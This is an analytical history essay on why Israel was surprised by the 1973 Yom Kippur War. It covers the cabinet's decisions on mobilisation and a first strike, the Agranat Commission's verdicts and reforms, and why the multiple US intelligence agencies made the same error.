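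Dayan then proposed calling up the air force's reserves and two armoured divisions, one for each front, a total of some 50,000 to 60,000 men. If the situation worsened by evening, the army could call up the rest. He argued that a full mobilisation "before even one shot has been fired" would make Israel look like the aggressor. He thought the army would lose only about eight hours by waiting.

Elazar wanted about 200,000 men, including four armoured divisions. He said reservists needed at least 24 hours to reach the fighting, so those called up immediately could fight on Sunday morning, while those called later might not be ready until Monday. A smaller force could block the enemy but not counter-attack. He doubted that the world would care whether Israel had mobilised 70,000 men or 200,000.

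Meir asked Zeira whether this alarm was different from the earlier ones. He said that it was, and that Egypt and Syria were ready to attack at any moment. He now thought the Soviets had left because they expected a war they could not prevent. But he still doubted that Egypt and Syria would attack. He said Sadat knew he would lose, had not yet given the order and might draw back at the last moment. "Maybe I am wrong," Zeira said, "but he knows that the balance of forces has not changed."

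Zeira had given up almost all of his estimate. He no longer claimed that the deployments were defensive or that the evacuation was a mystery, but he still relied on the estimate's premise, his belief about how Sadat judged Egypt's strength. His doubt had some basis, since Marwan had also allowed a one per cent chance that Sadat would change his mind. Zeira gave the ministers no figure for his own doubt.

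Meir handled the uncertainty more easily than the soldiers did. She weighed how a call-up would affect the economy the next day. She said that if war really came, that would be no disaster, but it would then be hard to understand why Israel had delayed for twelve hours. She thought it better to have the world angry with Israel and the army in a stronger position. Dayan told her he would not resign if she approved a large call-up, though he still recommended the smaller one.

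Elazar reduced his request to 100,000 to 120,000 men, made up of four armoured divisions, the air force and the reservists needed to bring the regular units to full strength. Meir sided with him. Elazar's bureau chief had already left the room at around nine, more than five hours after Lior's call, to tell the deputy chief of staff that at least the limited call-up could start.

### The rejected first strike

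Elazar argued that a pre-emptive strike would be an enormous advantage and save many lives. He said Israel's air force could destroy Syria's air force at noon and then its anti-aircraft missiles, leaving Israeli aircraft free to attack the Syrian army by 5 p.m. In one place, the minutes give the time needed to destroy the missiles as 30 hours, and Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War* repeats that figure. But Elazar said elsewhere in the meeting that destroying both the aircraft and the missiles would take three hours, and only the shorter time fits his plan.

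Dayan ruled out striking "even five minutes" before the Arabs did. Meir found a first strike very tempting, but said this was not 1967 and the world would not believe Israel. She formally left the decision open until later in the day, but at 10.15 she promised the American ambassador, Kenneth Keating, that Israel would not strike first. Kissinger passed the promise on to the Soviets and the Egyptians, and told the Israeli embassy that "we have hereby undertaken a commitment" on Israel's behalf.

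Meir and Dayan worried about American support during and after the war. Tsoref, in *Golda Meir’s Leadership in the Yom Kippur War*, adds that as foreign minister Meir had dealt with the aftermath of the 1956 Sinai campaign, when Israel had to give up what it had captured. She did not want to begin another war without American consent. Since 1967 Israel had also held wide territories between its enemies and its cities, which made it harder to argue that it had to strike first to survive.

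The ministers also discussed Marwan's suggestion to publish the plan, which Galili raised. Meir wondered about leaking news of the Soviet evacuation to foreign broadcasters. Dayan wanted to tell only the Americans, because he thought an announcement to many countries would look like an attempt to build an alibi. They settled on warning Egypt and Syria through diplomatic channels, and it is unknown whether publication would have worked.

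### How far politics explains the delay

Kipnis argues that these political reasons, not the intelligence failure, kept Israel from striking first and from mobilising fully. Meir had promised Kissinger long before October that Israel would not start a war, and she and Dayan were still as wary of giving him a reason to press for negotiations as they had been in the spring. Kipnis thinks they would have acted the same way even if Zeira had predicted the war correctly.

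The minutes support him on the first strike. Dayan said that the Americans would not let Israel attack first even if they were completely certain that war was coming, so a better estimate from AMAN would probably have made no difference.

Kipnis's case is weaker on mobilisation. Once Meir believed on Saturday morning that war was likely, she took about an hour to overrule her defence minister and accept the diplomatic consequences of a large call-up. She might well have done the same on Friday if AMAN had told her then that war was likely. Politics seems to have made ministers want stronger proof, and AMAN's estimate kept them from thinking they had it.

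The approaching election may have had a similar effect. Kalman and Di-Nur cite Bar-Joseph's argument that Dayan feared he and his party would suffer politically if he called Israelis away from Yom Kippur for nothing. Elazar's bureau chief also thought the election influenced the decision not to call up all the reserves. In the minutes, Dayan called his problem "internal and external" but then said the internal consideration did not hold, so the evidence for this motive is mostly other people's judgement of him.

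Kipnis also relies on Meir's broadcast on the evening of 6 October, in which she told the public that Israel had not been surprised. But she had good reason to say so to a frightened country, and when the attack began four hours earlier, she had told her ministers, "So they did surprise us, after all".

### The attack and the cost of the late call-up

At noon Dayan told the cabinet to expect war at six in the evening. Marwan's telegram had said only "towards evening", but by morning Elazar was basing all his preparations on six o'clock. Meir warned the cabinet that the time was uncertain and might be four. The ministers were arguing about what to do if Egypt attacked alone when the sirens sounded at about two. Lior came in to say that the Syrians had opened fire, and apparently the Egyptians too.

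When the attack began, the first reservists were at most five hours into a mobilization that Elazar thought would take at least 24. If Israel had begun the call-up during Friday's General Staff meeting, which started at 12.30, the earliest units could have been ready to fight about an hour before the attack, by his minimum figure. This may be optimistic, since the army generally allowed about two days to bring its reserves to the front. Still, most of the lost time came from Friday's decision to wait, and only about five hours from the delay on Saturday morning.

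The damage was clearest on the Golan. During the first night, before Elazar expected the reserves to be ready, the Syrians broke through in the centre and south against what Israel State Archives' *Forming the War Cabinet* calls "sparse Israeli forces", and nearly reached the bridges over the Jordan. In Sinai, the Egyptians widened their bridgeheads that night and surrounded many of the outposts along the Canal. An earlier call-up would have put more troops on both fronts.

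Calling up the reserves earlier would not have prevented all of the losses, however. The regular army's plan for the Canal assumed a limited attack, and its 16 manned strongpoints stood kilometres apart. The plan relied on the air force to help stop a crossing, but Kipnis notes that it also gave the air force two days to destroy missile batteries and attack airfields first. Reservists would also have faced two Soviet weapons, the Sagger anti-tank missile and the SAM-6 anti-aircraft missile, to which the Jerusalem Post's *At the cliff's edge* says Israel had no answer.

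Israel's leaders had also underestimated the Arab soldiers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*, Dayan admitted during the fighting that the Arabs' capabilities were "much higher than we imagined". This misjudgement helps explain why Elazar and Dayan left the reserves at home on Friday. They thought the regular army would hold even if AMAN was wrong.

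No one can reliably say how many of Israel's dead would have lived if the reserves had come a day earlier. The losses from not striking first should be counted separately, because Marwan's warning came in time for a strike and ministers refused it for diplomatic reasons. Those losses are also uncertain, since Elazar planned to begin at noon and needed three hours, so the Arab attack would have started before his aircraft had finished. On 7 October, with the Syrians close to the Jordan, Meir said that if it ever happened again, "we have to ignore the world and let the army start".

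## The Agranat Commission and the dispute over causes

The argument over blame began in cabinet on 7 October, the second night of the war, when Natan Peled, the minister of immigrant absorption, asked why the army had called up the reserves so late. Meir angrily asked whether he wanted a commission of inquiry immediately. The Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* describes how she put off an inquiry for weeks, telling newspaper editors that removing a few people from their posts would not solve the problem. Public pressure grew, and on 18 November the cabinet agreed to an official inquiry.

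### The inquiry and its reports

Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, chaired the commission and chose its other four members. They were Moshe Landau, a fellow judge; Yitzhak Nebenzahl, the state comptroller; and two former chiefs of staff, Haim Laskov and Yigael Yadin.

The cabinet asked the commission to investigate two subjects. The first was the information Israel had in the days before the war, and the assessments and decisions that soldiers and civilians based on it. The second was the army's readiness and its actions until it had contained the attack. Neither covered Meir's diplomacy earlier in 1973, so the commission had little reason to ask whether the war had political causes.

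Over the winter, before its first report, the commission held 140 sessions and heard 58 witnesses. The Center for Israel Education's *Full Agranat Report Released* reports more than 90 witnesses and 188 written statements for the whole inquiry.

| Report | Date | Length | What the public could read at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with the main conclusions | 1 April 1974 | About 40 pages | The report, released that night |
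| Second, with the reasons for them | 10 July 1974 | 423 pages | Six introductory pages |
| Final, on the first days of fighting | 30 January 1975 | 1,511 pages | 42 pages |

Sources disagree on some of these dates. The IDF and Defense Establishment Archives' *The "Agranat Commission" Report* dates the second report to July 1975 and the last to January 1974, which would put the final report before the first. The table uses the dates from *History in the Public Courtroom*, a dissertation on Israeli inquiries, and press coverage from the time supports them. JTA's *Behind the Headlines Agranat Report Seen As Whitewash of the Political Establishment*, published on 4 February 1975, mentions that the 42 pages came out the week before.

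Israelis therefore knew the commission's verdict in 1974 but not its reasoning. The army opened most of the full report to readers only in January 1995, after the newspaper *Ma'ariv* petitioned the Supreme Court.

### What the commission found

The commission put the main responsibility for the surprise on Zeira and Shalev. The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for their failure:

- They held stubbornly to the conception after it had become obsolete.
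- Zeira had promised the army enough warning for an orderly call-up, and he had no grounds for such an absolute promise.
- In the last days they explained away many warnings, taking Syria's deployment for defence and Egypt's for an exercise, although neither had any precedent in size.

The commission also faulted Zeira for excessive caution, because he had not taken "additional measures that were at his disposal" to learn more. The phrase was probably a veiled reference to the listening devices.

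The commission addressed AMAN's monopoly separately from the three reasons, later in the report. In paragraph 22, it found that only one body had evaluated intelligence. It concluded that this concentration, and the lack of an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, had "played a major role" in Israel's failure to see the true picture. This finding is consistent with the three reasons if AMAN's officers made the mistake and the monopoly left nobody in a position to correct it.

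The commission called Zeira an officer of outstanding intellect, but it faulted his readiness to act as the final arbiter on intelligence and said he could not remain Director. It recommended that Shalev leave intelligence work. It also called for removing Bendman, who ran the Egypt desk, and Gedalia, who had held back a subordinate's warnings in Southern Command.

The commission found that Elazar bore personal responsibility and should lose his post. It held that he should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week and an extensive one by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

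The commission treated the ministers differently, considering only their direct personal responsibility and leaving their responsibility to parliament for politicians to settle. It held that the standard of reasonable conduct did not require Dayan to order precautions beyond those that Elazar and Zeira advised. It praised Meir for deciding quickly and sensibly on Saturday morning to mobilise.

These judgements are hard to reconcile. The commission blamed Elazar for failing to guard against an error by AMAN, but excused Dayan for relying on the same estimate. Its argument was that no law made the defence minister a "Super Chief of Staff" who had to correct his general on military matters. But Dayan had been chief of staff himself, and he knew he could act against AMAN's estimate because he had done so in May, when he told the army to prepare for war despite Zeira's view.

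Shlaim lists five recommendations for reforming intelligence:

- The prime minister should have an intelligence adviser with a small, able staff, who would not cut off the agency heads from her.
- The Foreign Ministry's research department should become independent within the ministry and make its own political and strategic evaluations.
- Clear rules should govern which raw reports go to each research body, the defence minister and the prime minister.
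- AMAN should concentrate on military matters, recruit some civilians, and pass on the conflicting views of its own researchers.
- The Mossad should have a unit to evaluate what it collects.

Israel carried out these recommendations only in part, and in 2025 Roll still described AMAN as the leading national estimator. The fourth recommendation was the easiest to carry out and the most relevant to 5 October, when AMAN gave ministers a long review with no hint that its senior analysts had doubts.

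### Objections to the verdict

Elazar resigned on 2 April. He told the cabinet that the commission had not judged him and Dayan "according to the same criteria". Yitzhak Rabin, a former chief of staff who had just become labour minister, asked whether ministers could send the report back, because the commission had avoided the question of government responsibility. Rabin said in a 1980 interview, quoted in Al-Monitor (2013), that he would never have blamed the army unless the politicians shared the blame.

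Many Israelis agreed with him. JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report; Many See Elazar As Scapegoat* cites the newspaper *Haaretz*, which asked how far Dayan was responsible for appointing commanders whom the commission found unfit. Demonstrators demanded that Dayan and Meir resign, and Meir announced on 10 April that she would.

The columnist Amir Oren argues that ending AMAN's monopoly was Yadin's "pet project". Little had come of the Yadin-Sherf report of 1963, so Yadin used his seat on the commission to present its ideas again. Oren (2023) writes in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* that Yadin also asked Meir's confidants, hours before he agreed to serve, whether she would make him a minister. Oren adds that some commission members later admitted they had thought it crucial to keep her government stable.

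If this is right, it seriously undermines the commission's clearing of Meir and Dayan, but it does less to undermine what the commission said about the monopoly. Ten years before the surprise, Yadin already saw a danger in relying on one assessor, so he did not invent the idea in 1974 to protect anyone. But he came to the inquiry with a remedy in mind, and the members may not have looked closely at whether it would have worked.

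Gershon Hacohen, a reserve general writing in The Algemeiner, thinks the emphasis on intelligence protected the army's senior command by hiding how unprepared it was. This applies better to generals' later accounts than to the commission, which recommended Elazar's removal and criticised the army for having no detailed plan to stop a surprise attack with regular troops alone.

Analysts in 1973 had to weigh signs that pointed to war against many that pointed the other way. Shlaim argues that the commission, writing with hindsight, dwelt on the signs of war and paid too little attention to the others.

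### Whether Dayan heard another estimate

Dayan told the commission, "I never once heard an estimate that disputed that of the Military Intelligence head." Ginsburg reports that Dayan said everyone agreed war was unlikely.

This is probably true in a narrow sense. At Meir's consultation on 3 October, Shalev said a joint Egyptian and Syrian war did not seem likely to him, and nobody present disagreed. Meir put the borders on the agenda for the cabinet's next regular meeting, on Sunday 7 October, but the war began the day before. Zamir was the obvious person to offer a rival view, but he told the commission that the Mossad was "not a forum for assessments".

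Dayan had nevertheless heard much that did not fit the estimate. On 24 September Yitzhak Hofi, the head of Northern Command, told him and the General Staff that Syria was massing armour and anti-aircraft missiles on an unprecedented scale, and that Israel might get little warning of an attack. The next evening Meir telephoned him about King Hussein's warning.

Hofi's report changed Dayan's mind about Syria. Ben-Zvi writes that when Dayan visited the Golan on 26 September, he was struck that Syria had put its missiles at the front and not around Damascus. Thirty-one batteries now covered the Golan, up from one in January, and Dayan could think of no defensive reason for this. The army then increased its tanks on the Golan from about 70 to 188 by 5 October. Dayan had in effect made his own estimate of the Syrian danger and acted on it.

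The officials below him also disagreed. Zamir told the commission of a debate over whether Egypt was preparing for war or holding an exercise. According to Israel National News, he said that officials had not wanted to give Meir "an incomplete report". They seem to have thought they should settle the disagreement before telling the prime minister, but she needed to know about it.

On 2 April 1974 the tourism minister, Moshe Kol, asked Meir whether the Mossad and AMAN had received conflicting information. She replied that the reports had not differed and that the problem had been "in their assessment". The Israel State Archives interprets this to mean that the two agencies had assessed the reports differently, though she did not say how.

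Dayan had heard evidence against Military Intelligence's estimate and fears that it was wrong, but nobody whose job was to produce estimates had given him a different one. His testimony is therefore reasonable evidence of the monopoly's effects, but it does little to excuse him.

### The case that the monopoly was to blame

A second assessor would have made a difference in October 1973 only if it had reached a different estimate from AMAN's, ministers had believed it, and they had called up the reserves in time as a result. If each step had a 60% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded (an invented figure), the chance of all three would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The rival explanations of the surprise disagree largely about which step would have failed.

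Shlaim is the most optimistic about the first step. He holds that the monopoly was largely responsible for the narrow and dogmatic thinking in AMAN's estimates, because AMAN did not have to defend them against an independent evaluation. On this view, a second body would have reached a different answer, or at least forced AMAN to justify its own better. Ministers would then have heard by 5 October that war was a serious possibility, and they would probably have mobilised.

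The best evidence for this is that Mann in Northern Command and Luntz in the navy reached a different conclusion from AMAN's, though they had less secret material.

Zamir's record is less encouraging. He told the commission after the war that the Mossad's material had pointed to war unless Israel greatly changed its policy. But in December 1972 he had expected only local incidents, and on the night before the war he was still puzzled that Sadat would give up his chances with Kissinger. A Mossad research unit that shared his views might have rated the risk somewhat higher than AMAN did but still not recommended calling up the reserves.

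Shlaim also notes that no major Western or Communist power relied on a single evaluating agency. But his examples of surprise include the North Korean invasion of 1950 and the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, when the United States had several agencies and all were misled by a shared belief about what Moscow would do. He also sees a risk that the proposed adviser could narrow what a leader hears, as Walt Rostow did when he kept officials who doubted the Vietnam War away from President Johnson.

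### Zeira's need for closure

The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph gives more weight to Zeira's character. In work with the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, and separately with Rose McDermott, he argues that Zeira had a strong need for cognitive closure, meaning that he wanted definite answers and disliked ambiguity. People with this trait tend to settle on an answer early and then resist information that would reopen the question.

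This would explain why Zeira sounded more certain on 5 October as he had more unanswered questions, and why he refused Ben-Porat's request to call up a few reservists and kept the listening devices off.

Most of the evidence for this trait in Zeira is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A few people, including the paratroop commander Danny Matt, noticed his certainty before the war, so the diagnosis is not purely hindsight. But Zeira did not create the conception, and Shalev gave the same estimate on 3 October in his own words. AMAN also misjudged Egypt under other directors. It failed to recognise the escalation that led to war in 1967, and when Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to seek peace, it still thought the visit might be a deception.

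If Bar-Joseph is right, a second assessor would have helped by giving ministers an estimate that did not depend on Zeira. A different Director might have helped as much without any new agency, because by Bar-Joseph's count most of AMAN's senior analysts already thought war likely. But governments are not very good at judging the temperament of the officers they appoint, and a second assessor would have limited the damage from one bad appointment. The argument about personality therefore gives some support to the commission's reforms.

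### Method and deception

Zvi Lanir and Itai Brun, who both served in Israeli intelligence, think AMAN's analysts reasoned badly. The analysts relied on induction, drawing conclusions from past cases. Lanir argues that induction works for tactical questions, such as where a brigade will move next, but not for noticing that an enemy has changed its whole strategy.

Zeira told the commission that Egypt had massed troops at the Canal in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, and that an officer who sees this for the fourth time takes it as a sign of a drill. The three earlier cases were real evidence, but they could not show whether Sadat's reasons for holding back still applied.

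Brun recommends analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst lists every plausible explanation, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. The result for four facts that AMAN had by 5 October might look like this, though the ratings are only illustrative.

| Evidence | Exercise | Fear of an Israeli attack | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
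| Largest emergency deployment AMAN had seen | Poor fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| 70 of 85 ramps to the water improved in one sector | Fair fit | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Soviet families leaving in a hurry | Poor fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| Egyptian officers free to sign up for a pilgrimage | Good fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |

Only the pilgrimage counts against a planned attack, and Egypt could easily have faked it. In its review, AMAN instead began with one explanation and asked whether each fact could be made to fit it, and nearly every fact could.

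A second agency would not have fixed this by itself. If its analysts had trained in AMAN and reasoned the same way, Israel would have had two inductive estimates that agreed, and ministers might have felt even safer. Lanir and Brun's explanation implies that a new assessor would have had to reason differently, and that AMAN could have learned to do so on its own.

Deception poses a similar problem. Shlaim describes how Egypt and Syria welcomed Kissinger's peace efforts in September, planted stories in a Lebanese newspaper about neglected Soviet equipment at the Canal, and dug in Syrian tanks as if for defence. He also counts Palestinian gunmen's kidnapping of Soviet Jews in Austria as a decoy.

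Shlaim draws on Barton Whaley's study of the 1941 German invasion of Russia, which found that good deception makes the evidence less ambiguous by giving the victim a clear but false explanation. Egypt's exercise gave Israel such an explanation.

The evidence is against deception being the main cause. If it had been, a second assessor reading the same intercepts and newspapers would have been deceived too. But Mann and Luntz were not fooled by Egypt's cover story, and AMAN's own review listed almost all the expected signs of war. The deception gave analysts who already doubted that war was coming a defensible reason to keep doubting it.

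### Politics and confidence in the army

The explanations so far assume that a better estimate would have changed what ministers did. Kipnis doubts this because he thinks Meir's diplomacy and her promise to Kissinger would have held Israel back anyway. Oren agrees that the commission ignored diplomacy and adds that Israel's leaders feared the cost of a call-up three weeks before an election.

Oren also rejects the idea that groupthink in AMAN caused the surprise, because the conception came from documents and discussions to which Marwan had access, not from analysts persuading one another. Intelligence officers also argued about the conception, disagreeing over whether Egypt had received Soviet Scud missiles and whether Soviet instructors controlled them. After weighing both views, they decided that the missiles were probably not yet available to Egypt's army.

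They were wrong. Oren says that the Scuds had been in Egypt since early summer, while Ben-Zvi dates their arrival to late August. Under the conception, missiles that could strike deep into Israel were one of the things Egypt was waiting for before going to war, so by AMAN's own reasoning, their arrival before October made war more likely. Whether the Scuds had arrived was a question of fact, which a second assessor could have examined without any special insight into Sadat's mind.

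Oren argues that the real groupthink was the belief that the regular army could stop an attack on both fronts. He says that Dayan and Elazar set AMAN's estimate aside 36 hours before the war, and that Meir and several ministers joined them later that day. They began to act as though war were possible, but did not call up the reserves because they expected the regular army to hold. If Oren is right, a second assessor who raised the probability from "low" to "medium" would not have changed that decision.

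Ben-Zvi explains why leaders might revise their view of an enemy's intentions but not of its strength. People notice tanks moving to a border because the movement is a sudden break with routine. An army that absorbs new missiles over several months improves gradually, and each delivery is small enough to fit the existing estimate of its strength. Israel knew about the new weapons, but its generals still assumed that the air force could both protect the country and support the troops on the ground.

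Both men overstate how far the leaders had moved away from AMAN's assessment. Ben-Zvi says that by the morning of 5 October everyone but Zeira had abandoned the conception, partly because Zamir had obtained conclusive word of an attack. But Zamir did not meet Marwan until late that evening, and at midday Elazar still thought war was less likely than not.

The best reply to Oren is that Elazar was waiting that day for better evidence before asking for the reserves. A rival estimate would not have had to persuade the whole cabinet, because it might have been enough to give Elazar, the chief of staff, grounds to propose a call-up.

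Even so, Oren and Ben-Zvi identify a gap in the commission's reforms. A research unit in the Mossad or the Foreign Ministry could give a second opinion on whether Egypt would attack, but it would have no particular knowledge of whether Israel's own regulars could hold the Canal for two days. Answering that required comparing the two armies, and the people who knew most about Israel's army were the generals whose plans were in question.

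### Surprise as a normal risk

Some scholars of intelligence think no arrangement would have made Israel safe from surprise. Shlaim places the attack among surprises that occur when expectations that were once realistic have gone out of date. Organisations make this worse, because an agency with a settled view tends to pick people and reports that support it, and those people then send more reports of the same kind. Shlaim thinks reforms can make such failures rarer but cannot eliminate them.

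One of his safeguards is to state assumptions explicitly, so that analysts notice when new evidence contradicts them. This is sensible, but the conception was already about as explicit as such a premise can be. AMAN could name the weapons Egypt was waiting for, and it still misjudged their arrival. Someone also has to check the assumptions, preferably someone whose reputation does not depend on them.

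The American political scientist Richard Betts is more pessimistic. He argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable and that the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who use intelligence rather than the analysts who write it. More assessors give a leader more opinions to choose from, and he may choose the one he already holds. If Betts is right, Dayan, who trusted the regular army, could have heard a warning from a second agency and still not called up the reserves.

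Meir's conduct gives some reason to doubt this. Nobody had asked her to choose at Friday's meeting in her bureau, but when Dayan and Elazar disagreed in front of her on Saturday morning, she overruled Dayan within about an hour.

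## The United States in 1973: several agencies, the same mistake

In 1973 the United States already had what the Agranat Commission went on to recommend for Israel. Several agencies assessed foreign threats, and they reported to different masters. None of them issued an official warning that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Four agencies were involved:

- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analysed information from all sources for the president. Its director, William Colby, also led the other agencies and chaired the board on which they agreed joint assessments.
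- The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), under Ray Cline, did similar work for the secretary of state.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) assessed foreign forces for the Pentagon.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted foreign communications. A directive barred it from producing "finished intelligence", so it could report what it had heard but could not issue its own judgement of whether war was coming.

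The NSA was therefore in much the same position as the Mossad, while the other three could all have contradicted one another.

### The forecasts of spring and summer

The Americans took the war scare of May 1973 about as calmly as Zeira did. In the CIA's *Middle East Military Situation* (1973), a memo of 5 May, officials told Kissinger they doubted that Sadat would try a major operation within six weeks. On 17 May the agencies issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate without dissent. According to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), a booklet of essays on documents the agency had released, the agencies thought serious fighting "unlikely in the next few weeks". They believed that Egypt could raid Sinai but not seize and hold any part of it, and that Syria's help would "matter little in military terms".

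The same estimate also explained well why Sadat might fight anyway. If diplomacy disappointed him again, the agencies wrote, he might be unable to resist using force to make the United States act. He would then attack despite the military consequences, without hoping for military gains. AMAN's conception did not account for this motive.

INR took the argument further. On 31 May, Cline sent the acting secretary of state, Kenneth Rush, a memo by Roger Merrick, the bureau's Egypt analyst. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified records, found the memo after a fifteen-year search. Merrick argued that Sadat would start a war to draw the great powers into the dispute, and he foresaw long oil embargoes. The National Security Archive's *The Secrecy Court of Last Resort* (2009) quotes his conditional forecast that renewed fighting by autumn would become "a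 better than even bet" if the coming United Nations debate produced no movement.

INR had joined the May estimate two weeks earlier, but the two documents do not really conflict, because the estimate covered the next few weeks and INR's later paper extended to the autumn. Merrick mainly added a probability and a deadline. The State Department's own Near East office rejected his view, and he recalled that the two offices argued about it until the war began.

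In July a joint study by the CIA and the DIA stated flatly that the Egyptian army could not cross the Canal in force. This mistake fits Rezk's argument in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'* that analysts understood Sadat's intentions fairly well but misjudged what his army could do. Her argument is convincing for May, but by October the CIA's analysts were getting Sadat's intentions wrong too.

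### The last week before the war

In late September the CIA had a detailed Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights, apparently the one that American intelligence sent to Israel on 29 September. Another CIA report had described the Syrian movements as war preparations disguised as training, and mentioned a joint operation with Egypt.

Kissinger, by now secretary of state, asked the CIA whether it believed the plan and thought Syria would attack. Richard Kovar, the agency's top Middle East analyst, and his colleagues based their answer mainly on their view that Syria would lose. According to GBH's *The CIA and the Hazards of Middle East Forecasting* (2013), they replied that an attempt to retake the Golan had "no hope of success" and would cripple the Syrian army, a risk the cautious Assad would not take.

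On 30 September Kissinger also asked the CIA and INR for immediate assessments. The CIA called the military moves "very ominous" but thought Sadat had been turning to political and economic pressure because the Arabs were not ready for war. INR said it could not exclude an attack but considered the chances "dubious", roughly the opposite of what its own analyst Merrick had written in his memo four months earlier. Cline later said he wrote a private warning for Kissinger on 5 October but could not get it to him in time.

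The joint Watch Report of 4 October rated major hostilities "unlikely for the immediate future". On 5 October the CIA wrote that the Egyptian exercise might be larger and more realistic than earlier ones but did not look like preparation for an offensive. In its bulletin of 6 October, it said that an attack made "little sense" for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for Syria. The DIA made similar judgements. Even after news of the fighting arrived, the agencies' Watch Committee found no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive, and suggested that each side might have been reacting to the other's precautions.

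### The NSA's unofficial warning

Some NSA analysts did expect war. *The Yom Kippur War of 1973, Part One*, an article from the agency's internal history series, describes how their number grew during September. They could not publish this view, so the agency sent a briefer to tell the other agencies in person. She was a research intern who had joined the Middle East office a few weeks earlier. She was not an expert on the region, but she briefed well and had experts supporting her.

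Her audience on 4 October was sceptical. Daniel Graham, an army general on Colby's staff, was worried enough to have her repeat the briefing for Samuel Hoskinson, the intelligence community's Middle East expert. Hoskinson thought that the political climate was wrong for an attack and that all her evidence could equally have come from an exercise. The Watch Report predicting no war came out that afternoon.

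*NSA Was Right* (Keeley, 2023) helps explain why analysts at other agencies ignored the NSA's conclusion. The NSA was sending out about 200 reports a week on Egyptian and Syrian preparations, more than most analysts could read. Some of the evidence was technical, such as changes in how the Egyptians protected their communications. An NSA specialist might see at once that this was unusual, but CIA analysts tended to take it as part of a big exercise. In London, Colonel John Davies drew the same conclusion as the NSA from the heavy signals traffic in early October, and his colleagues ignored him too.

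Keeley's description of the NSA as certain that war was coming is probably too strong for the agency as a whole. The NSA's *The Yom Kippur War of 1973, Part Two* notes that the briefer had no visible support from senior officials, and raises the possibility that this was deliberate, since the agency would look very good if she was right and its leaders could disown her if she was wrong. Leaders who were certain of an invasion would surely have gone to the briefing themselves.

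The ban on the NSA publishing finished intelligence did harm, because a written warning might have reached Kissinger, who was uneasy enough that week to keep asking questions. But the analysts who heard the NSA's conclusion on 4 October rejected it on the merits. Some years later the government gave the NSA the right to publish. Having that right in 1973 would have put the disagreement on record but would not have settled it.

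### How far the Americans relied on Israel

On 23 October 1973, while the war was still going on, Kissinger discussed the surprise with his senior staff. Cline's explanation, quoted from the minutes in Shalom's *US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger on the Yom Kippur War*, was that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves", and Kissinger did not contradict him.

Cline was defending his profession in front of his minister, and blaming Israel was convenient for everyone in the room, but others described the same influence. Charles Allen, who helped write the Watch Report of 4 October, said forty years later that the vigour of Israel's replies to American queries had "a tremendous effect on agency assessments". Ambassador Keating told Meir on the morning of the attack that Washington's first telegram about the troop concentrations had sounded close to panic. The American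 attaché then went to the Israeli army and was given a reassuring briefing. The embassy also asked Israel what the Egyptian and Syrian deployments meant, and was told they were defensive.

Inside the DIA, some senior estimators accepted Israeli evaluations uncritically and overrode more cautious junior analysts, according to officers interviewed for an essay in the CIA booklet. Israel had excellent intelligence and far more to lose, so American analysts reasonably assumed that it would detect a major attack and ask for help. But they took Israel's calm as evidence that the danger was low, when much of that calm came from AMAN's belief about Egypt.

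On 5 October Zeira similarly took comfort from Washington's silence, and Scowcroft's reply that evening matched AMAN's view. Each government therefore treated the other's opinion as support for its own, although the American opinion was based partly on what Israel had told Washington.

"Brainwashed" is still too strong, because American analysts had reached the same belief about Arab weakness on their own from the same 1967 war. William Quandt, who handled the Middle East on Nixon's staff, recalled that Israel's victory left an impression of Israeli brilliance and total Arab incompetence. A 1971 CIA handbook stated that the Arab fighting man lacked the "physical and cultural qualities" for effective military service. Even if Israel had given no answers that week, the CIA would probably have argued that Egypt and Syria would not start a war they were sure to lose.

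### What the post-mortem found

Colby asked his Intelligence Community Staff, a group separate from the offices that wrote assessments, to find out what had gone wrong. Memos in the CIA's *Post-Mortem on Middle East War* (1973) show that the head of the Office of Current Intelligence, which had sent many of the mistaken reports to the White House, objected. He did not want "amateurs" to judge professionals, and proposed a committee of officers who had been directly involved. He admitted in the same memo that honesty would be difficult enough. Colby's staff did the work anyway, and found in December that the agencies' main conclusions about the likelihood of war had been "quite simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong.

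The fullest summary is in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975* (Shryock, 1977). Richard Shryock, who had much of the responsibility for the programme, wrote partly from memory, but his account matches the released passages. The staff read everything the agencies had published on the subject since May and reviewed thousands of raw reports. They found that analysts had received plenty of information pointing to an attack, and traced the failure to one argument. Analysts had reasoned that an Arab attack could only end in disaster, that any rational person could see this, and that Sadat and Assad were rational and so would not attack.

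The argument fails if a leader can gain something from a war he loses, which is what the agencies themselves had written in May. The post-mortem called Merrick's memo "a case of wisdom lost", but Shryock thought it never satisfactorily explained how the analysts had lost it. He mentions several things that hardened their view:

- Earlier alarms had come to nothing.
- The Arabs had lost one war after another to Israel.
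- Israel itself did not expect an attack.

Later reviewers also pointed to problems within the US government. Colby had just abolished the office that wrote national estimates, and its replacement was not yet working properly. Several of the CIA's most knowledgeable Middle East analysts had moved to other jobs. Kissinger had withheld a warning of war that Brezhnev gave him in person that summer, much as Meir kept her secret diplomacy from AMAN. These problems probably made the analysis worse, but they don't explain why INR and the DIA, which had not been reorganised, reached the same conclusion as the CIA.

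### Why three assessors can be little better than one

Kissinger told his staff on 23 October that he had been uneasy enough to ask for intelligence estimates even though Israel's ambassador had assured him there would be no attack. He received two, and the conclusion of both was that an attack was highly improbable. A second agency's agreement should add more confidence if that agency could easily have disagreed.

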